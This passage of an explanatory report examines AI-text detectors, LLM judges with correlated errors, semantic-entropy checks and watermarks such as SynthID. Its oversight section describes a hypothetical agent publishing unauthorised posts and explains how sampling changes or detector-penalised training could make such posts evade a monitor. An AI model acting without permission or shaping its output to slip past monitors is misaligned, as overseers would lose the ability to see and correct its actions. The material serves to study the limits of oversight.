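A threshold meant to wrongly flag 1% of human-written texts therefore flagged 40% of formal essays by native English-speaking students. Another public detector, chatgpt-detector-roberta, flagged 56% of such essays at a threshold meant to give the same 1% rate. The much lower figure of 5.5% comes from a stricter threshold, which is usable only if the machine-written texts resemble those in the training data.

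Single advertised error rates are hard to interpret. Pudasaini and colleagues note that Turnitin, whose detector is widely used in education, reports a false-positive rate below 1% for whole documents. Even if that is accurate on average, the rate could be much higher for one group of writers.

Previous audits mostly warned about false accusations against non-native English writers. Smirnov found that detectors could usually distinguish these writers' essays from machine text, but had more trouble with formal writing by native speakers. The grammar experiment shows that the two groups can overlap, since using a grammar checker makes a non-native writer's prose more like the prose that detectors flag.

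### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Smirnov claims that a detector can't both generalise to new generators and treat formal writers fairly, because the signal that lets it generalise also makes it unfair to them. Across 56 public detectors, the correlation between fairness and AUROC on new generators was −0.85, and no detector did well on both.

The correlation exaggerates the trade-off. The plot left out 20 detectors that were weak on both measures, and leaving them out is enough to create a negative correlation. If the two qualities were unrelated and evenly spread, excluding the quarter of detectors that were weak on both would produce a correlation of about −0.36. The absence of any detector that did well on both is better evidence, although one called fakespot came extremely close, with an AUROC of 0.995 and a fairness score of 0.4955, just below the cutoff of 0.5.

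Attempts to remove the bias support the claim more directly. Smirnov tried six kinds of fix, including deleting the typicality signal from the network and penalising the detector during training for using it. Some left detection intact but didn't protect formal writers overall. Others ruined detection of new generators and still didn't remove the bias. Recalibrating on formal essays reduced the share flagged from 68% to 42%, but stronger versions could raise another group's rate to as much as 80%.

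All this applies to detectors that rely mainly on typicality. Human and machine writing may also differ in other ways that carry over to new generators, and large general-purpose models seem to be able to find some of these differences.

### Detecting the output of newer models

In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 chat models as detectors, without training them for the task. They asked each model only whether a person or a machine had written a text, and why. Each model also wrote 1,000 texts, mostly of 150 to 300 words, on the same topics as 1,000 human texts. The table gives average accuracy on equal numbers of human and machine texts, where guessing would score 50%.

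| Texts written by models from | Detectors from 2023–early 2024 | Detectors from 2024–25 | Detectors from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–early 2024 | 51.5% | 61.8% | 94.6% |
| 2024–25 | 51.9% | 61.9% | 95.1% |
| 2026 | 52.6% | 57.7% | 91.5% |

The newest texts were somewhat harder to detect. Detectors from 2026 missed 13.4% of them, compared with 6.1% of the texts from 2024–25. But detection improved by much more than that. The oldest detectors called nearly everything human. Detectors from 2024–25 wrongly flagged 36.5% of the human texts, and those from 2026 wrongly flagged 3.6%.

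The best models had little trouble with new text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 99.2% accuracy across the 15 generators, and GPT-5.5 scored between 98.4% and 99.0% on each. Gemini's lowest score, 94.2%, was on its own writing. Some other models were better at detecting their own output than that of their contemporaries, but Yuan and colleagues found no general advantage or disadvantage for models judging their own text.

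An accuracy of 99.2% on equal numbers of human and machine texts means that the true-positive rate exceeds the false-positive rate by about 98 percentage points. The inequality from Sadasivan and colleagues then implies that TV is at least about 0.98. Machine text in this test was still clearly distinguishable from human text, three years after the prediction that the gap would close.

These results have several limitations. The human texts come from a public dataset, so the 2026 models may have seen some of them in training. All the generators received similar instructions, and nobody tried to disguise the output. The 3.6% false-positive rate is an average over many kinds of writing, and the rate may be higher for formal prose. The detectors' explanations of their decisions are also a poor guide to how the detectors work. In these explanations, formulaic structure and vague language often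 appeared as signs of machine writing, but clear organisation appeared as evidence for both human and machine writing.

Untrained people do far worse, with accuracy often close to chance, according to earlier studies cited in *LLMTrace* (Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues, 2025). Pudasaini and colleagues report that GLTR, a 2019 tool that marked how predictable each word was to a language model, improved readers' ability to recognise generated text.

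*LLMTrace* is a collection of English and Russian texts from 38 generators, including old and new models. Detectors that Tolstykh and colleagues trained on it correctly classified about 98% of texts. The methods that need no training did much worse, with an AUROC of 0.58 for DetectGPT. Leaving all of one developer's models out of training barely reduced the trained detectors' performance on that developer's output, at least for the three families tested.

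In a harder task, detectors had to find the machine-written passages in mixed documents. They seemed to do better on newer generators, with F1 rising by 0.11 per year. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of machine-written passages a detector finds with the share of its finds that are correct. Tolstykh and colleagues attribute the rise to the generators' size rather than their release date, because the oldest generators in the test were also the smallest. F1 was 0.29 to 0.50 for those small models and 0.83 to 0.90 for leading commercial ones. The small models were also rare in the training data, so size may not be the whole explanation.

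The findings of *LLMTrace* and the study by Yuan and colleagues are compatible because their methods differ. *LLMTrace* trained its detectors on many of the generators they were later tested on, while the other study used chat models as detectors without further training. Together they suggest that a detector's quality and training data matter more than the generator's age. The 2026 texts lend some support to the fear that each new model would be harder to detect than the last, but the effect is small for the best detectors.

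### Changed settings, rewriting and mixed texts

A detector that is accurate on one set of machine texts may be inaccurate on another set from the same model. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) had one small Llama model write texts with 37 different sampling settings. Changing the settings could lower a detector's AUROC from 0.99 to 0.01.

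An AUROC of 0.01 is far worse than guessing, because it means the detector nearly always ranked machine texts as more human than the human texts. Its scores still separated the two groups, but in reverse order. The human texts in this study had a perplexity of 14.3. The model's texts had a perplexity of 4.1 at a temperature of 0.7 and 38.1 at a temperature of 1, so an ordinary change of setting took them from much more predictable than human text to much less predictable. A detector that flags only low perplexity will miss text that is too erratic, although a test for deviations in both directions could catch some of it.

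Rewriting can also sharply reduce detectors' accuracy, but it doesn't always. When Baidya and colleagues had a small model rewrite ChatGPT's answers, the lightly changed answers were usually at least as easy to detect as the originals, probably because the small model added patterns of its own. Heavier rewriting lowered most detectors' AUROC, though it generally stayed above 0.85.

Many users revise a machine-written draft before they send it. In *LLMTrace*, trained detectors were noticeably worse at locating machine-written passages in text that human editors had worked on than in human text where a model had filled gaps. The detectors also did worse on long documents, finding 84% of the machine-written passages in texts of up to 200 words but only 15% in texts of 2,000 words or more. They rarely marked human passages by mistake, so almost all their errors were omissions. More text helps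 detection when it all comes from one source, but a few machine-written paragraphs are easy to miss in a long document of mixed authorship.

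## What statistical tells can and cannot do for oversight

A tell is a measurable feature of an output that suggests a machine made it, such as low perplexity or a word that models overuse. How reliable a tell has to be depends on how it is used. A detector that is often wrong about single texts can still give a good estimate of how much of a large collection is machine-written. Even a detector that does well at both tasks can be a poor way to supervise an AI system.

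### Accusing one writer

Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays, 5% of them machine-written. Its detector catches 90% of the machine-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It therefore flags 450 of the 500 machine-written essays and 95 of the 9,500 human ones. If the university accuses everyone it flags, 83% of the accusations are correct. In general, the share of correct accusations is

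πt / [πt + (1 − π)f]

where π is the share of machine-written texts, t is the true-positive rate and f is the false-positive rate.

The result depends heavily on the false-positive rate, f. One detector in the previous section flagged 40% of formal human essays at a threshold meant to flag 1%. If all the university's students wrote formally and the other figures stayed the same, the detector would flag 3,800 innocent students and 450 guilty ones, so only 11% of the accusations would be correct. A teacher with one flagged essay can't tell which false-positive rate applies to its writer.

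To make 99% of accusations correct at this base rate, the university would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05%. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector is that good would take a test on roughly 6,300 essays by similar writers with no false alarms. The share of correct accusations also depends on the base rate. If half the essays were machine-written, 99% of accusations would be correct at the 1% false-positive rate and 69% at the 40% rate, although the detector would be no better.

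### Estimating a share

Someone who only wants to know how much of a collection is machine-written can correct for the detector's errors. The detector flags a share F = πt + (1 − π)f of the texts, so

π = (F − f) / (t − f)

With the 40% false-positive rate, the university's detector flags 42.5% of the essays. The formula gives (0.425 − 0.40)/(0.90 − 0.40) = 5%, which is correct. With 10,000 essays, the standard error of this estimate is about one percentage point. A detector can thus give a fair estimate of the total even when it is useless for accusing anyone.

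But the formula works only if t and f are accurate for these writers. If the university assumed a false-positive rate of 1% when the true rate was 40%, it would estimate that 47% of the essays were machine-written, however many essays it tested.

Weixin Liang and colleagues published a method in 2024 that doesn't classify individual texts at all. They treated the peer reviews submitted to a conference as a mixture:

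P(x) = (1 − α) P_human(x) + α P_machine(x)

They estimated word frequencies for the two parts from reviews written before ChatGPT and from reviews they had a language model write. They then chose the α that made the observed reviews most probable. For several AI conferences held after ChatGPT's release, they estimated that language models had written or substantially changed 6.5% to 16.9% of the text. In a 2025 study, Liang and colleagues applied the method outside research. They estimated that the share had reached about 18% in consumer complaints about financial products and up to 24% in corporate press releases by late 2024.

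Homogeneity makes it easier to estimate how much of the text in a large set of reviews is machine-written, because a habit that recurs across thousands of texts is easy to detect in aggregate. The same habit can't prove that a model wrote any one review. The word frequencies behind these estimates also go out of date. Writers who delete "delve" from their drafts make the estimate too low, while people who adopt ChatGPT's vocabulary in their own writing make it too high. Researchers can update the machine-written samples with reviews from newer models, but any new human writing they collect may already be influenced by chatbots.

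### Supervising an AI system

A company that supervises its own AI agents usually knows that a machine wrote their output. It needs to know whether the output is correct and whether the agents did anything they shouldn't have. Signs of machine origin help in narrower cases, such as finding posts an agent published without permission or checking whether a human reviewer let a chatbot write an approval.

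In these cases, average accuracy matters less than which texts the detector misses. If an agent publishes ten unauthorised posts and the detector has an independent 90% chance of catching each one, it will almost certainly catch at least one. But the misses probably won't be independent. Dubois and colleagues found that changing the sampling settings can take a detector from nearly perfect to ranking almost every text the wrong way round. The same settings would hide all ten posts. Penalising the agent in training whenever a detector caught it would also push it toward text that the detector misses.

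Supervisors also ask a model the same question several times to see whether its answers agree, or ask a second model to check the first. Both techniques rely on variety, so they work less well when outputs are too alike.

### When every answer is the same

If ten answers to "Who designed this bridge?" name six different engineers, the model is probably guessing. A common method groups repeated answers by meaning and measures uncertainty by the entropy of the groups. This method can make a wrong answer look reliable if the model repeats itself whether or not it is right, because all ten answers then fall into one group and the entropy is zero.

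*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured how often this happens by sampling ten short answers from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions. All ten answers fell into one group for 40% of the questions when Liu grouped them by comparing their pairs of neighbouring letters, and for 79% when Liu used embeddings. On the 40%, the entropy of the groups was always zero, so its AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones was 0.5 by definition. The average entropy of the model's next-token predictions, which requires only one answer, had an AUROC of 0.603.

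Neither signal is good. Over all 790 questions, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.599, and the two versions of group entropy had about 0.55 and 0.54. Liu also tried grouping answers with a separate network that judged whether each implied the other. This left a single group for only 6% to 9% of the questions in a subset of 200, yet the AUROC was still about 0.5. The network often separated paraphrases, so the groups may have been mostly noise. Still, the result shows that getting more than one group isn't enough to restore the signal.

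The amount of repetition varied widely between model families on the same 200 questions:

| Model | Questions with one group | Average groups per ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 28.5% | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.5% | 7.3 |
| Zephyr 7B | 4.0% | 8.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0% | 7.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.5% | 9.3 |
| Qwen3 14B, base model | 1.0% | 9.3 |

The Qwen3 base model has the opposite problem. If nearly every answer falls into its own group, entropy is high for almost every question, so it again can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

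These figures need an independent check, because they depend heavily on answer length and some of them conflict. On 50 questions, the share whose answers all fell into one group dropped from 32% to 8% when Liu raised the answer limit from 40 tokens to 200. Liu merges two answers when their similarity is at least 0.4. Raising that threshold should leave fewer questions with a single group, but the reported share rises from 28% at 0.3 to 55% at 0.5. In another test, Mistral 7B had one group for 63% of 30 questions at a threshold of 0.6, which is hard to reconcile with the 1% in the table.

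Liu's evidence for blaming DPO rather than supervised fine-tuning is weak, because each stage of Zephyr's training reduced the average number of groups by about 0.6.

Other signals of uncertainty can work better than token entropy on some tasks. On school maths problems, the model's accuracy was 84.4% overall and 93.2% on the half with the lowest token entropy. It was higher still, at 96.0%, on the half with the shortest answers, probably because harder problems tend to get longer answers.

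### Judges that make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly have one language model grade another, since people can't read all the output. If the judge has learned the same error as the other model, it will mark that error as correct.

To measure this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, needed a measure of similarity that high accuracy doesn't inflate. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. Their measure is

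κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the probability that the two models choose the same option, and c_exp is the probability expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Suppose two models are each 80% accurate on questions with ten options. If they were independent, they would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong option 0.4% of the time. If they actually agree 75% of the time, κ is (0.75 − 0.644)/0.356, or about 0.30. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent models would.

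Nine judges marked free-form answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Models more similar to a judge tended to get higher scores from it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65, but they were still significant for every judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

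Similarity also matters when one model trains another. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger model gained less when the two were more alike, because the smaller model's labels then added little new information. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

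The most worrying result is that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this when they compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. They don't know why it happens, though the trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern in up to 349 models. In one case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection.

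A natural response is to use a panel of judges from different companies. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two of the three datasets, the judges decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, they chose the better of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label counted as correct.

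If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, they carry as much information as

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent judges. On the first dataset φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/4.13, or about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

| Dataset | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge | Effective votes, models | Effective votes, people |
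|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.5 | 4.0 |

People's errors were correlated too, but much less. When all nine models gave the same answer on the first dataset, they were wrong 9% of the time. Equally accurate judges with independent errors would almost never all agree on a wrong answer.

The comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because Kohli identified the best single judge after seeing the results. Many items were also ambiguous enough that people disagreed about them, so some "errors" may be defensible readings that the models share. Even defensible readings are a problem, though, for a supervisor who wants the judges to stand in for people.

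Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of judge, and found that their errors were correlated. The results don't show whether shared training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters caused the correlation.

Forecasts show similar overlap. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. By the formula above, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. If the study measured errors against yes-or-no outcomes, the gap between models and people may be smaller than it looks, because a surprising outcome would make every forecaster wrong in the same direction, however independently they worked.

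### Marks added on purpose

Instead of relying on accidental tells, developers can add a signal deliberately. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe SynthID-Text, the watermark that Google uses for its Gemini chatbot. It changes only how the program draws each token:

1. The program combines the last four tokens with a secret key to produce a random seed.
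2. The seed determines several scoring functions, each of which gives every possible token a 0 or a 1.
3. The program draws a set of candidate tokens from the model's normal distribution and pairs them off.
4. The candidate with the higher score under the first function wins each pair, with ties broken at random. The winners meet again under the second function, and so on until one token is left.

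Someone with the key can recompute the scores. Watermarked text has a higher average than other text.

The watermark needs uncertainty to work with, so overly typical output weakens it. This is easiest to see with two candidates and one scoring function. If the candidates are the same token, which happens with the collision probability C, the winner's average score is 1/2. If they differ, at least one of them scores 1 three quarters of the time. The overall average is therefore

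C/2 + 3(1 − C)/4 = 3/4 − C/4

In the earlier example where "oak" had a probability of 40%, C is 0.248 and the average is 0.688. If "oak" makes up 95% of the answers, as in Parikh's census, C is 0.904 and the average is only 0.524. Text without a watermark averages 0.5. Reaching an average three standard errors above 0.5 takes about 64 such choices in the first case and about 3,900 in the second. Dathathri and colleagues note that the same limit applies to the real system, though it typically uses 30 scoring functions and so needs less text.

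In the configuration the researchers recommend, the watermark also makes different responses to the same prompt somewhat more alike. With two candidates per match, each token still keeps its original probability on average over the random seeds, and users' ratings of nearly 20 million Gemini responses showed no loss of quality.

Watermarks have a large advantage over tells in false positives. Text written without the key gets effectively random scores, so a formal human writer should average about 0.5, like anyone else. A tester can therefore calculate the false-positive rate instead of estimating it separately for each group of writers.

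A positive result still doesn't prove who wrote a text. Anthropic has adopted a version of SynthID-Text, and its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that the mark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press releases drafted by people could carry the mark after Claude cleaned up or translated them. A translation does carry it because Claude chooses every word, but light proofreading is unlikely to leave it because Claude chooses too few of the words. According to Anthropic, the signal is weak in short passages, factual statements and code, and a complete rewrite removes it.

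Images and other files can carry a cryptographically signed record of where they came from, and C2PA is the common standard for this. Nobody can forge the signature without the signer's key, but taking a screenshot or converting the file to another format can remove the record.

| | Tell | Watermark | Signed record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must cooperate | Nobody | The developer, and anyone who runs the model | The developer, and every program that handles the file |
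| What a positive result suggests | The output resembles known machine output | A particular model chose some of the words | A named company's tool made or processed the file |
| Where it often fails | Formal human writing, new generators | Short, factual or rewritten text | Screenshots, conversion, re-saving |

None of the three can show that a person made something. A text without a watermark may come from a model that doesn't use one, or from an open-weight model whose user turned the watermark off.

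### What European law now requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires some of these marks. Companies that provide generative AI systems must mark the systems' output in a machine-readable form, and organisations that use such systems must label deepfakes and certain texts on matters of public interest. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, but providers had until 2 December to start marking the output of systems already on the market.

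The code of practice is voluntary. It calls for more than one kind of mark, including digitally signed metadata, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the code adequate in July. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories as of 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba or xAI. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show the authorities by other means that they comply.

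Critics argued that watermarks would make AI writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters had agreed with major providers on a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Many comments, reviews and social media posts are shorter than that.

Checking the marks is harder than adding them. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks for all its current models, but six older ones may not carry the mark reliably when a user changes the temperature or other sampling settings. Only approved organisations, such as regulators, news media and researchers, can check text for the watermark, though anyone can check a file's signed record. Each detection key works only for its own watermark. Google is sharing SynthID with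 other companies, including OpenAI and Nvidia, but a teacher with an essay that has no signed record still has no single place to check it for every major model's watermark.

### Can tells keep up?

Supporters of tell-based detection can point out that it is the only method that works without the developer's help. It covers older texts and output from open-weight models or from anyone who deliberately avoids a watermark. Results for retrained image detectors and for the best chat models of 2026 also suggest that tells change but do not disappear.

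Dathathri and colleagues argue against relying on tells because better models may write more like people, and because someone has to keep retraining and recalibrating the classifiers. Developers also have a commercial reason to remove tells, since readers dislike them. Anthropic names two that often appear in AI models' writing, the construction "this isn't X, it's Y" and the overuse of "quietly", and developers could train later models to avoid both. Article 50 requires providers to add marks that software can detect, but it doesn't require them to preserve any habit of style.

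The evidence so far suggests that tells will not vanish soon, as supporters argue, but also that nobody should build a safeguard on them, as critics argue. After each model release, a detector's error rates are unknown until someone collects new samples, retrains it and measures its errors again. Researchers who estimate the machine-written share of press releases can revise their figures later, but a university can't easily undo an expulsion. A company that uses a detector to watch for unauthorised posts by its own agents may not notice when it stops working, because it would report fewer posts, just as it would if the agents had stopped posting.
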